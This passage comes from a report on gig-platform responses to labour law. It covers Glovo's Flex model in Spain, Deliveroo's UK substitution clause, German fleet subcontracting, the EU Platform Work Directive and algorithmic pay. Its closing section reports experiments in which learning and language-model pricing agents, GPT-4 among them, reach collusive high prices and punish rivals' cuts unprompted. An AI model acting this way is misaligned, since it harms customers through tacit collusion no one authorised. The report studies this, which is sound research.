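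In Huck's *How Spain’s attempt to fix the gig economy left riders worse…*, Glovo said the model offered the "flexibility, autonomy and independence" most of its couriers valued. The company's general manager cited a survey in which 80 percent preferred freelance work to formal employment. Many couriers may well have wanted to choose their own hours, but that doesn't mean they wanted the new pay system.

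Flex also let couriers send substitutes. *Bending the Algorithm* quotes officials of CCOO, one of Spain's largest unions, who said that some account holders rented their log-ins to others and that some accounts were active for 18 to 20 hours a day.

### Was Flex legal?

Glovo has won most of the known cases about its later models. By July 2025, it had won all 20 of its challenges to social security bills and fines in Spain's central administrative courts. But 18 of them concerned a more flexible version of the slot system that Glovo used from January 2019 to August 2021, so they provide only limited support for Flex.

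The clearest ruling on Flex came in November 2026. El Derecho's *El TSJ de Extremadura declara que no existe relación laboral* (2026) reports that Extremadura's regional high court found Glovo had overcome the presumption of employment. The court cited couriers' freedom to refuse orders, log in and out, work for other companies and use substitutes, and found that no rating system affected who got work. The decision can still go to the Supreme Court, according to Región Digital's *TSJEx da la razón a Glovo respecto a inexistencia de relación laboral* (2026).

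Other judges sided with the inspectors. In June 2025, one found that Glovo had misclassified more than 3,500 couriers, because it set prices and pay, managed their schedules, bore the economic risk and compensated customers for thefts (Catalan News' *Judge rules over 3,500 Glovo couriers were misclassified as self-employed*). The reference to schedules suggests the case was about one of the slot systems.

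In June 2026, the high court in Murcia upheld the registration of 140 Glovo couriers as employees. El Derecho's *Altas en la Seguridad Social de repartidores de Glovo* explains that the labor courts had already issued a final decision on those couriers. The Murcia judges followed that decision because administrative courts can consider worker status only as a preliminary question. They didn't order Glovo to pay costs because they thought the case raised important legal doubts.

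The rulings differ partly because the courts weigh different facts. The case that Flex couriers are self-employed looks strongest on control over hours and refusals, which the Extremadura court emphasized, and weaker on prices and ownership of the platform, which had also counted against Glovo in 2020. The multiplier was supposed to strengthen the case on prices, but Pardo Gabaldón doubts that couriers could set their own in practice, and the pay evidence justifies that doubt.

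### Glovo's competitors

Just Eat responded to the Rider Law by signing a union agreement that gave its directly employed couriers regular salaries, paid leave and limits on working days. The agreement didn't cover its subcontractors' couriers.

Deliveroo left Spain at the end of 2021. It had less than 5 percent of the market, so it had less to lose than Glovo.

Uber Eats stopped using self-employed couriers and hired fleet companies, which employed the couriers instead. In August 2022, it told couriers they could work as freelancers again after the summer, according to Brave New Europe's *Uber Eats joins Glovo in abandoning Spain’s Rider’s Law*. CCOO Región de Murcia (2026), in *CCOO celebra la decisión judicial del TSJMU*, attributes the reversal to unfair competition from companies that hadn't complied. Uber Eats was still using freelancers in October 2025, after Glovo had stopped.

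The law alone does not easily explain Glovo's response, because all four companies faced the same presumption of employment but made different choices. They also differed in how much business they had in Spain and how much they relied on their own couriers.

### Just Eat's lawsuit

In November 2024, Just Eat sued Glovo for €295 million in lost profits. It argued that Glovo had gained an unfair advantage by breaking labor law, and estimated that false self-employment had saved Glovo more than €645 million, Crónica Económica reported. Under Spanish competition law, Just Eat had to show that Glovo had broken the law and gained a significant advantage as a result.

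A commercial court in Barcelona dismissed the claim on July 10, 2025. The judge ruled that Flex and the later slot system had given couriers enough independence to be self-employed. He added that Just Eat hadn't proved its losses. About 80 percent of Just Eat's business came from restaurants that delivered their own orders, while Glovo's couriers handled about 80 percent of Glovo's business. Glovo had also expanded more aggressively, and by June 2025 it had 53.8 percent of the market, compared with 14.5 percent for Just Eat.

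The judge noted that Just Eat's position hadn't improved after Glovo began employing couriers. This is weak evidence that Glovo's earlier savings didn't matter, because only about six months had passed and a company can keep customers it won while its costs were lower.

The judge also praised the free market and accused the labor inspectorate of harassing Glovo. Pardo Gabaldón, a labor law professor, thinks these remarks did not belong in a judgment, but he agrees with the result. Despite his own doubts about Flex, he thinks it is too early to find unfair competition before the labor courts have ruled on the model. Just Eat could still appeal.

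### The criminal case and the move to employment

A change to the criminal code in December 2022 made it possible to imprison people who hire workers under false self-employment. Prosecutors filed a complaint against Pierre, and a Barcelona court summoned him to testify in December 2024.

On December 2, the day before his appearance, Glovo announced that it would employ its couriers. La Marea (2024) reported that the change would affect about 15,000 people and cover all of Glovo's services in more than 900 cities. Glovo's German parent, Delivery Hero, said in a statement carried by Digital Journal that it wanted to "avoid further legal uncertainties". Glovo maintained that Flex was legal and later blamed the switch on harassment by officials.

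The switch didn't end the criminal case. In July 2026, Pierre asked the court to close it, and his lawyers suggested that the labor inspectorate had "secondary motivations", according to Público's *El jefe de Glovo pide el archivo de la causa* (2026). In September, instead of closing the case, the investigating judge ended the inquiry and moved Pierre a step closer to trial, according to Libre Mercado's *El jefe de Glovo, a un paso de ser juzgado* (2026).

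In an order that is not a conviction, the judge called it an "unquestionable reality" that couriers had continued to work under the same conditions after the 2020 ruling. That overlooks the end of the slots and the score, a change that mattered to couriers even when it made them worse off. He had stronger grounds for writing that Glovo set the price of deliveries and organized the work through its algorithm.

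Glovo began employing couriers in January 2025. It said in June that 80 percent of them were on salaries, and it completed the change in July. According to CCOO Región de Murcia, some work for Glovo directly and others for subcontractors, but the union gave no breakdown. It also claimed that the Murcia court had barred Glovo from outsourcing its main activity. However, the court's reasoning, as reported by El Derecho, concerned the final labor ruling on the 140 couriers, not the use of subcontractors.

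In March 2026, Glovo announced plans to lay off 750 couriers in 60 cities, El Cronista reported. That is about 5 percent of the number it had promised to employ. The layoffs may reflect the higher cost of employing couriers, but Glovo could also have been closing unprofitable areas. As employees, the couriers at least had the legal protections for collective dismissals.

### What the delay was worth

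Flex, the free log-in model, let Glovo postpone the cost of employing its riders by about 41 months, from August 2021 to January 2025. Delivery Hero put the cost of the switch to employment at roughly €100 million. If that is the annual cost, Glovo saved about €340 million in total. Just Eat's figure of €645 million is much higher, but Just Eat was seeking damages and may have included years before the Rider Law.

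The government's demands could cancel out those savings. Fines since the law's approval had reached €205 million by December 2024, according to Digital Journal. EUobserver reported that the social security administration was demanding €450 million in fines and unpaid contributions, which Delivery Hero was challenging in court. The two sums probably overlap, and some of the money may be for the old slot systems rather than Flex.

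*Bending the Algorithm* argues that Glovo's strategy of redesigning its app backfired and may have left the company worse off than if it had complied from the start. The late deliveries, protests and criminal case support that view, but the financial result depends on appeals that are still undecided. Glovo may have saved nothing if it has to pay the full €450 million, but if it wins most of its appeals, it will have kept much of the savings and had more than three extra years to build its market share.

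The fines don't compensate couriers for the paid leave and other employment protections they went without during those years, or for the lower earnings some had under the new pay system. If CCOO is right about why Uber Eats changed its model, slow enforcement also made it harder for competitors to keep employing couriers.

In August 2026, Spain's labor ministry began a public consultation on extending the Rider Law to all digital platforms, RTVE's *Trabajo lanza una consulta pública* (2026) reported. A wider presumption of employment would still let companies prove that their workers are self-employed. If the Extremadura case reaches the Supreme Court, the court could decide whether an app like Flex is enough to prove self-employment.

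## Substitution clauses and fleet companies as routes around employment

Glovo tried to keep its couriers self-employed by giving them more freedom in the app. A platform can also leave the app mostly unchanged and change who is legally responsible for the work. Deliveroo did this in the United Kingdom with a substitution clause, which lets a courier send someone else in their place. In Germany, platforms increasingly use fleet companies, which hire couriers or drivers and supply their work to the platform. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2, 2026, covers the use of fleet companies in a single article.

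### Why a substitute matters

The rule that employees must do the work themselves also applies to "workers", an intermediate category in British law. Under the 1992 act on trade unions, someone without an employment contract is a worker only if she undertakes "to do or perform personally any work or services" for another party. The laws on the minimum wage and working time use similar definitions, as law professor Gwyneth Pitt explains on the UK Labour Law Blog (2024). A courier who may send anyone she likes in her place has not promised to deliver the food personally, so she does not meet these definitions.

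A limited right to send a substitute doesn't rule out worker status. British courts have accepted people as workers when they could send a replacement only if they were unable to work, or could send only someone who already worked for the same company.

The Court of Appeal's *Stuart Delivery v Augustine* (2021) concerned an even weaker right. Stuart's couriers booked time slots with guaranteed pay of £9 an hour. A courier could offer an unwanted slot to other couriers through the app, but if nobody took it, he had to work or face penalties. Often 300 to 500 hours of slots a week, about 10 percent, went unclaimed. The appeal tribunal had called the courier's right "a right to hope that someone else in the pool will relieve you". The Court of Appeal agreed that Augustine was a worker.

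Stuart lost partly because it kept control over who could replace a courier. A platform that wants to use substitution as a defense has to give up much of that control.

### Deliveroo's new contract

In November 2016, a month after a London tribunal ruled that Uber's drivers were workers, the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain asked Deliveroo to bargain over the pay and hours of riders in Camden and Kentish Town, in north London. Deliveroo refused, so the union applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order a company to recognize a union, but only if the union represents workers.

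Deliveroo sent riders a new contract on May 11, 2017, twelve days before the hearing began. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Decision on whether to accept the application* (2017), the covering letter drew particular attention to the substitution clause. A rider could have someone else do all or part of a delivery without asking Deliveroo, even after accepting the order. The main exception was that the substitute could not be someone whose contract Deliveroo had ended for a serious breach. The rider had to pay the substitute and was responsible for any mistakes the substitute made.

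Deliveroo also dropped its rules on branded clothing and its ban on delivering for other companies, the law firm Clarkslegal reported in *Deliveroo*. The committee found that the earlier contract had involved much more control, but both sides agreed that the committee should judge the case on the new contract.

Deliveroo's app needed no new feature for substitution because riders could lend a friend their phone or share their password. The day after sending the contract, Deliveroo asked riders to make sure that a substitute carried the rider's phone so that customers could still track their orders.

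Few riders had any reason to use the clause, because a rider who didn't want to work could stay offline or refuse orders without penalty. In Deliveroo's survey, 14 of the 65 riders who answered the question had used a substitute or knew someone who had, so the number who had used one themselves may have been much smaller.

The committee heard about two cases in detail. One rider regularly let a friend use his account and kept 15 to 20 percent of the fee, or 56 to 75 pence of the usual £3.75 per delivery. Another rider accepted an order in a café, then handed his phone to a colleague because he wanted to keep talking to his wife. The union's lawyer doubted this story. The committee called it "a little surprising", but said that even a staged example showed what a rider could do.

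The committee was also puzzled that Deliveroo interviewed and trained riders and checked their criminal records if almost anyone could then take their place. The union's explanation was that the right to send a substitute did not really exist. The committee disagreed because Deliveroo allowed substitution in practice and at least one rider made money from it. It considered Deliveroo's motive for writing the clause irrelevant. Since riders didn't have to do the work personally, they weren't workers, and the union's application failed.

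### The Supreme Court's reasoning

The High Court let the union challenge this decision on only one ground, the right to form and join trade unions under Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Supreme Court therefore had to decide whether the riders were in an employment relationship in the Convention's sense, which depends on many factors and on how the work operates in practice. It did not reconsider whether they met the British definition of a worker.

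The UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously in November 2023 that Deliveroo riders were not in an employment relationship. According to its press summary of *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023), the court found riders' "virtually unfettered" right to appoint a substitute totally inconsistent with such a relationship. It also noted that Deliveroo didn't end riders' contracts for refusing orders or being unavailable, and let them work for competitors at the same time. Lewis Silkin (2023), the law firm that represented Deliveroo, says the key question was whether the right was genuine, not how often riders used it.

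There is some logic to counting a substitution right that a rider has never used, since a tenant can also have a real right to end her lease early and never use it. If only actual use counted, two riders with the same contract could have different statuses because one had once lent a friend her phone to work in her place.

But the court gave a lot of weight to a clause that most riders ignored. Pitt argues on the UK Labour Law Blog that a substitution clause can't settle a rider's status by itself, because British courts already accept some substitution by workers, and that judges should look at how much substitution takes place. She adds that personal service is a poor test of employment, since a self-employed portrait painter also has to paint the picture herself. Wolters Kluwer's *Not Delivering*, a commentary on the judgment, objects that two riders' behavior decided the status of all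 the others.

These objections are persuasive about the substitution clause, but they don't prove that the riders should have won. Riders' freedom to refuse orders and work for competitors was also evidence of independence, and they used it far more than the right to send a substitute. But Deliveroo set the fees and wrote the contract without negotiation.

Strictly, the judgment concerns trade union rights in one part of London. Its practical effect is wider because the committee had also found that the riders weren't workers under the Employment Rights Act, which defines "worker" in nearly the same way as minimum wage law. According to Pitt, more than 50,000 people were delivering for Deliveroo in the UK.

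### A Dutch court gives the clause less weight

Eight months earlier, the Dutch Supreme Court had ruled that Deliveroo's riders were employees, although their contracts also allowed substitution. Deliveroo had employed riders in the Netherlands until 2018, when it stopped renewing their contracts and offered only self-employed work. WageIndicator's *March 2023* summary of the case lists facts that pointed towards employment. Riders had no influence over their pay, Deliveroo changed the contracts on its own, and it paid riders every two weeks without waiting for an invoice.

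The Dutch court found that freedom to choose one's hours and send a replacement is typical of self-employment, but that the other circumstances outweighed it, according to De Brauw's *Dutch Supreme Court delivers landmark decision* (2023). The court also doubted that a rider could build a business on substitution, because it didn't appear possible for him to work through the platform and have substitutes working for him at the same time, according to the law firm Littler.

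The British committee had found a similar limit, since a rider's account worked on only one device at a time and he could not use it while a friend was borrowing it. The Dutch court considered the substitution clause unimportant because of this kind of limit, but the British committee needed only to establish that the rider was allowed to use a substitute.

### Rented accounts and identity checks

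The Central Arbitration Committee found that when a rider used a substitute, Deliveroo would not know the substitute's identity, or even that there was one. Deliveroo's contract required riders to have permission to work in the UK and made them responsible for ensuring that their substitutes had it too. The committee was worried about public safety and food hygiene, but decided that the risk was a matter for Deliveroo.

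An account becomes more valuable when new couriers can't get one. In 2017, Deliveroo was taking on very few riders in Camden, to avoid having too many for the available work, and one person who wanted to deliver there had to borrow an existing account. Someone without permission to work has an even stronger reason to rent an account, and may struggle to recover their earnings if the account holder keeps them.

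Spain has had the same problem. Union officials said it occurred at Glovo, and researchers writing in Social Europe found evidence that a delivery company in Spain had condoned account rental, which let undocumented couriers work.

British employers can be fined for hiring someone without permission to work, but this system of checks and fines did not cover self-employed riders and their substitutes. Under political pressure, Deliveroo began registering substitutes and checking their right to work in 2024. In mid-2025 Deliveroo, Uber Eats and Just Eat promised the government they would check riders' faces more often. In December 2025 Parliament passed the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act, which extends the law on illegal working to companies that use gig workers and other contractors. The act lets ministers set the start date by regulation.

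Checking that substitutes have permission to work gives Deliveroo back some of the control it gave up in 2017, but probably doesn't make its riders workers. In the Stuart case, the company relied on earlier Court of Appeal guidance about which limits on substitution create a duty of personal service. Under that guidance, requiring a substitute to be as qualified as the original person generally doesn't create one. A check on permission to work looks like a requirement of this kind. A rule that only Deliveroo's existing riders could act as substitutes would be riskier, because it would resemble Stuart's system.

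### How a fleet company works

A courier who works through a fleet company may well be an employee of that company rather than of the platform. The platform pays the fleet company for completed deliveries. The fleet company hires the courier and owes her wages, sick pay and social insurance contributions, while the platform still uses its app to tell her where to go.

Suppose a platform pays a German fleet company €7 per delivery and a courier makes two deliveries an hour, so the company receives €14 an hour. Germany's minimum wage in 2026 is €13.90 an hour, which leaves 10 cents for contributions, sick pay, equipment and profit. If orders slow to one and a half an hour, the €10.50 the company receives doesn't cover the wage. The platform pays nothing for waiting time, so a fleet company in this position has to lose money, find a better contract or break the law.

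Germany is a useful example because fleet companies now do much of the work in both ride-hailing and delivery. The table is based on the 2026 article *The Regulatory Implications of Subcontracting Practices in Germany’s Location-Based Platforms*, which draws on reports by Fairwork, a research project that rates platforms' working conditions.

| Platform in Germany | Who engages the couriers or drivers |
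|---|---|
| Uber and Bolt (rides) | licensed fleet operators, often car rental companies |
| Uber Eats | only subcontractors since it entered the market in 2021 |
| Wolt | a mixed model, with subcontractors quickly replacing direct employment |
| Lieferando | direct employment, but a shift to subcontractors began in May 2025 |
| Flink | direct employment for all couriers |

The platforms had different reasons for using fleet companies. Uber briefly tried independent drivers but turned to licensed operators because of court rulings and Germany's passenger transport law. Food delivery platforms used fleet companies to lower costs, expand or shrink their workforce more easily, and avoid the risk of fines for false self-employment. Lieferando already employed its couriers, so it did not face that risk. Its decision to cut about 2,000 courier jobs in 2025 was probably more about cost and flexibility.

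The apps still direct the work. In ride-hailing, they set fares, assign trips, and reward or penalize drivers. Fairwork also heard from subcontracted workers whose platform accounts disappeared after they tried to set up a works council. A courier can effectively lose her job when a company that isn't her legal employer closes her account.

Using fleet companies is legal, but Fairwork found that many of them broke labor law. They paid couriers per task and nothing for waiting, so earnings often fell below the minimum wage, which German law requires for every hour worked. Some couriers worked up to 15 hours a day to make up for this. Many fleet companies also denied them paid holidays and sick leave.

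Some fleet companies also hide part of the pay. They register a courier for a "mini-job", a form of low-paid employment with lighter social insurance rules and a limit of €603 a month, then pay the rest in cash. At the minimum wage, €603 covers about 43 hours. A courier who works 160 hours is owed at least €2,224, so €1,621 would go undeclared. Even if she receives the full amount, she may lose protection that depends on her declared pay, such as pension rights.

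Fleet companies often pass work to further subcontractors, which makes it hard for inspectors, and sometimes couriers themselves, to identify the employer. Fairwork has linked subcontracting to similar informal conditions in Poland and Serbia. It found recurring violations but did not report the share of couriers affected.

### Shared liability or direct employment

One of two remedies German officials are considering would make platforms liable if their subcontractors failed to pay the minimum wage or social insurance contributions, as companies already are in construction and parcel delivery. This would give platforms a reason to check their fleet companies. But couriers would still have to report violations, often without knowing which company was responsible, and there would have to be enough inspectors to follow up.

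The other remedy is to require platforms to employ couriers directly. Germany banned subcontracting in the meat industry in 2020 after similar problems there. Responding to a broadcaster's investigation of criminal structures among delivery subcontractors, labor minister Bärbel Bas called direct employment the "only chance" for more transparency, according to heise online's *Criminal allegations*. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) also supports a ban.

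On September 25, 2026, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, asked the government to require direct employment in food and grocery delivery. The resolution isn't binding, and no draft law had been published by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The proposal also leaves out ride-hailing, where fleet companies are just as common.

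Germany has already strengthened enforcement. A law in force since January 2026 gives the customs unit that investigates undeclared work more access to digital business data. Delivery platforms are now on the list of high-risk industries, where employers need handwritten signatures on employment contracts. The law doesn't change who counts as the employer.

### What the EU directive requires

The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) requires every member state to adopt a presumption of employment, which applies when the facts indicate that a platform controls and directs the work. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status* explains that authorities can also start the process themselves. The outcome therefore doesn't depend entirely on couriers being willing to sue.

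The directive doesn't ban substitution clauses. The EU court's Yodel decision, which Glovo's lawyers had used to redesign its app, treats a real freedom to send substitutes as evidence of self-employment. In 2024, when the directive was still a proposal, Pitt doubted that it would necessarily stop Deliveroo's method. The presumption of employment should still make that method harder to use. In the Camden case, the union had to prove that the riders were workers, while under the directive a platform has to prove that they aren't. Deliveroo might still have won, because the committee believed its evidence that the right to substitute was real. The result would depend on whether a national court followed the British approach or weighed all the facts, as the Dutch court did.

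The presumption is less useful against fleet companies, because a courier who already has an employment contract with one may mainly need a solvent company that will pay her. Article 3 requires member states to ensure that people who work through intermediaries have the same level of protection as those with a direct contract, and to make platforms and intermediaries jointly liable "where appropriate". Each government therefore decides how much responsibility a platform has for a subcontractor's unpaid wages. Verfassungsblog's *Tilting at Windmills?* had warned during the negotiations that subcontracting could become a loophole.

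The directive also regulates algorithmic management, which means using software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. Platforms must tell people about the automated systems that monitor or make decisions about them, and may not process data on their emotional or psychological state. People can contest significant decisions and ask for a human to review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Most of these rights also apply to the self-employed, so a platform can't avoid them just by keeping its couriers as contractors. The rights are of little use to someone working on a rented account, because the platform would send its explanation of a decision to the account holder.

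### The December 2026 deadline

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the directive's deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a report in the Hungarian news outlet 444. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), published on December 1, left Lithuania out of its count. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had carried out parts of the directive.

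About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. The Czech Republic's draft law includes a presumption of employment and would require platforms that employ people there to register with the labor inspectorate. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected the law's main provisions to apply from January 1, 2027. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, reported unions' warnings that some governments planned to use the new legislation to weaken existing protections.

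The delay matters because EU directives generally bind governments, not private companies. A courier in a country without the new presumption usually can't rely on it in a case against a platform, and has to use existing national law. Countries that missed the deadline risk fines from the EU court, but those fines would not go to couriers.

It is too early to tell how platforms will respond in the four countries that met the deadline. The main contract change visible so far is the move to fleet companies in Germany, which began years before the deadline. If more governments adopt a strong presumption of employment but only weak liability for subcontractors, platforms elsewhere will have a reason to do the same.

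## Whether software or managers chose the responses

Platforms carried out most of the responses described so far through software, but managers and lawyers probably chose them. The dates, public filings and internal documents mostly support this. However, a system trained to increase profit could find some of these responses without instructions, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

### Three explanations

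A platform's response to a rule may be planned, with managers and lawyers deciding what to do and engineers building it. It may also be learned, when a model that sets prices or assigns trips is trained to increase profit and changes its behavior because the rule has changed what is profitable. The third possible explanation is market adjustment, where nobody chooses the result.

A response planned by managers would differ from one chosen by pricing software. Managers can read a law before it takes effect, so their response can start before the rule costs the company anything. It is likely to begin near a legal deadline and stop at the city or state line. It can also involve contracts, lawsuits and new app screens, which a pricing model doesn't control.

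A model trained on past results would normally change its behavior only after costs change, and only in the settings it controls. Suppose a city sets a minimum pay rate per minute and a dispatch model is trained to maximize profit per hour. Long deliveries become less profitable, so the model might start to favor short ones without anyone programming that preference. The change would probably be gradual and could differ between neighborhoods or workers.

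Market adjustment should also be gradual, but it would affect platforms that left their settings alone.

### Evidence that people chose

The removal of the tip prompt from checkout in New York City looks planned, because two separate models would be unlikely to produce the same change in one city in the same week.

Uber Eats and DoorDash could also have foreseen the benefit. In June 2023, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published projections of how the pay floor would affect the industry in 2025. If customers kept tipping, the apps would make a gross margin of $725 million. If tipping disappeared, cheaper orders would raise deliveries from 173 million to 200 million and the margin to $838 million, while couriers' total net earnings would fall from $2.3 billion to $1.8 billion. The projections were public six months before the companies moved the tipping prompt,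 but they don't show that either company acted on them.

The companies had discussed limiting access even earlier, when they proposed a freeze on new couriers at times of low utilization. Uber Eats also told the city that it would have to limit service in less busy areas to reach 60 percent utilization, and that apps would shorten their delivery distances. It then capped log-ins four months before the utilization threshold applied. Because the threshold was not yet adding costs, a model that reacted only to costs could not have been responding to it.

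The 2024 ride-hailing lockouts are also unlikely to have come from a model, because the benefit to the company was delayed. Locking drivers out in May 2024 could not hold down the pay floor until March 2025. A system trained on the profit from each trip or each week would not be rewarded for an effect ten months later, so someone at the company had to know about the threshold and plan for it.

In its comments to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), Uber called the alternatives to lockouts "less effective", which suggests that people at Uber had compared the options. TLC chair Do called the lockouts "deliberate choices" and Uber defended them as necessary, but neither suggested that the software had produced them by accident.

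The most direct evidence that managers chose the response comes from California, where an internal email described Uber's Project Luigi as a project about AB5. Uber's spokesman said the revised app would "further strengthen drivers' independence", according to PYMNTS. That is a legal aim, and a model trained on fares and trips would not have been optimized for it.

The table compares the main cases. Its last column is an inference from how the apps work, because the companies have published little about their systems.

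| Response | Evidence that people chose it | What software may have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Tip prompt moved in New York | One city, the week of enforcement, reasons given in court | Little |
| Ride-hailing lockouts in New York | Uber's comments, messages to drivers, a negotiated end | Which drivers to lock out, and when |
| Log-in caps for New York couriers | Earlier proposals to limit access, an early start | The number of places each hour |
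| Flat fees in Seattle | Company announcements, an offer to drop the fee if the law changed | Other fees on each order |
| Threat to leave Minneapolis | Public statements and lobbying | Nothing |
| Uber's California redesign | Internal email, statements to drivers and riders | Which driver got each rider |
| Glovo's Flex model in Spain | Interviews with managers, six months of engineering work | Which courier got each order |
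| Deliveroo's substitution clause | New contract and covering letter before a hearing | Nothing |

In several of these cases, managers chose the policy and software applied it day to day. A program may have picked which driver to lock out at 3 p.m., but managers had made the decision to restrict access.

### The exceptions

The longer waits in Seattle could have arisen without any decision by the platforms, since higher pay can lengthen waits when workers are free to join. The fall in Grubhub tips there didn't require a decision either, because the company kept its old tipping prompt. If software bugs caused DoorDash's missing payments in New York, as the company said, then no one chose to withhold that money.

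Two changes are harder to attribute to either software or managers. Uber Eats' ordinary service fee in Seattle seems to have risen along with its new flat fee, and either a manager or a pricing model could have raised it. In New York, Uber Eats and DoorDash "at times" set default tips below 10 percent in 2026. Online companies often show different versions of a screen to different customers and keep the one that performs best. If the low defaults came from such a test, employees wrote the options and software picked one, but there is no public evidence that they did.

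If software learned to respond to the rules without managers choosing the response, the evidence should be easiest to find in how platforms assign orders. Seattle's rule gave platforms a reason to bundle orders, but bundling fell. This is only weak evidence against a learned response, because there were fewer orders to combine.

Managers can also override pay software. Sekharan, Kasliwal and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Volatility*, studied Blinkit, an Indian company that delivers groceries within minutes. Its pay rates changed several times a day with order size, weather and the number of available riders, but managers adjusted some pay by hand during rain or strikes. Workers in Delhi said that managers raised pay for a few days after a strike, then cut it below the level that had caused the strike. The study shows that software and managers can both set pay at the same company, but the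 researchers had pay data for only 41 orders, too few to show how common this is.

### Pay that varies from trip to trip

Companies leave the most to software when they let it set the pay for each trip. Veena Dubal, the law professor who criticized Uber's reversal in California, calls one form of this "algorithmic wage discrimination". She argues that companies use detailed data on workers, location and demand to pay people different hourly amounts for much the same work, under formulas that keep changing. Workers then can't predict their pay or tell why a colleague earns more. Her evidence comes largely from fieldwork with drivers, who can't see the formulas.

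Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, tested some of these concerns with Uber's records. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps drivers use data protection law to request their data. 258 British drivers contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

Uber had taken a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25 percent. In February 2023, it introduced dynamic pricing in London, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. The table compares the year before the change with the year after, except in the last row, which compares January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024.

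| Uber drivers in the audit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per logged-in hour, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour from accepting a trip to drop-off, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving to and on trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Uber has said that its share is stable, and its mean share per trip did stay at 25 percent, but it began taking a larger share of the fare on expensive trips. If Uber takes 20 percent of a £10 fare and 30 percent of a £30 fare, its mean share is 25 percent, but it keeps £11 of the £40, or 27.5 percent.

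Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Those whose pay did not fall tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. This fits Dubal's concern that pay may depend on behavior, but drivers who accept more trips may earn more per hour simply because they wait less. The audit did not test whether Uber would offer two drivers different pay for the same trip at the same moment.

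Binns and colleagues also argue that pay became unpredictable. A statistical model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay very poorly. However, a model trained on 2017 trips did fairly well. The 2022 data may be part of the problem, since Uber changed how it recorded fares that year.

The drivers had volunteered, and those with complaints may have been more likely to volunteer. The numbers of drivers and passengers were also changing, and Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay. Their figures on Uber's share are more convincing, because the share had been fixed until Uber changed the system.

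Uber's managers decided to introduce dynamic pricing. The audit can't show whether they also asked for a larger share of the fare on expensive trips, or whether this resulted from a model trained to increase profit. It also doesn't show that Uber made the change in response to a rule. The UK Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that drivers were workers and that their working time included waiting for a trip, but the change came two years later and Uber still didn't pay for waiting.

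*FairFare* (2025), a smaller American project, had similar difficulties. It collected records of 76,625 rides from 45 drivers and found that fees took 30 percent of what customers paid. Uber doesn't announce when or where it changes its pricing models and says it may run tests it hasn't described. Without those dates, outsiders can't reliably compare pay before and after a change.

### Algorithms that raise prices without instructions

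Experiments on pricing provide the best evidence that software can reach a profitable result nobody asked for. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and three other economists simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run profit from each action and gradually favors the better ones. The sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually raised them again.

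Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with GPT-4. Two agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each received both agents' past prices and its own sales and profit. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperating or avoiding price wars.

The economists tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each, and prices ended above the competitive level under both. One set mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. The other repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and it led to higher prices and nearly a monopolist's profit. A later version of the paper reports that the main result also holds for GPT-5.2.

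To test what kept prices up, the economists then reset the simulation to an earlier round and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. In 3,024 tests, the agent's next price rose by about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. Written concerns about a price war therefore contributed to the high prices, but the effect was modest.

High prices are less likely when there are many sellers or the sellers differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar market with DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model.

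| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two with long-term goals | 22% |
| One with long-term and one with short-term goals | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to data | 7% |
| Three with long-term goals | 36% |
| Four with long-term goals | 11% |
| Five with long-term goals | 3% |

Labor platforms often have only one or two large rivals in a city, which is closer to the conditions that produced high prices. But Uber and Lyft differ in size and in the data they hold, and their systems may differ too.

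How a company sets up its agents also affects the prices they choose. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in a market where customers always buy from the cheapest seller. Agents that saw their rivals' full price history and set a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their strategy only every 25 rounds moved toward competitive prices.

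In that study, 25 of 28 pairings of older learning algorithms had ended near the competitive price after ten million rounds. Pairings without full information about rival prices typically took about 600,000 rounds to get there. New York's restaurant apps complete more than 600,000 deliveries in two days, so if each delivery counted as a round, software could learn a response quickly.

Some evidence comes from a study of German gas stations by Assad and colleagues, cited in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). Margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) points out that the study could not observe what the software had learned, so the software's vendor or the station owners might have chosen the higher margins. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the research, says the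 size of the threat from self-learning algorithms is still disputed.

All of this work concerns prices charged to customers, not workers' pay, and none of the experiments imposed a pay rule partway through. The experiments make it plausible that a model could find a response to such a rule, but they don't show that one has.

### What an audit would need

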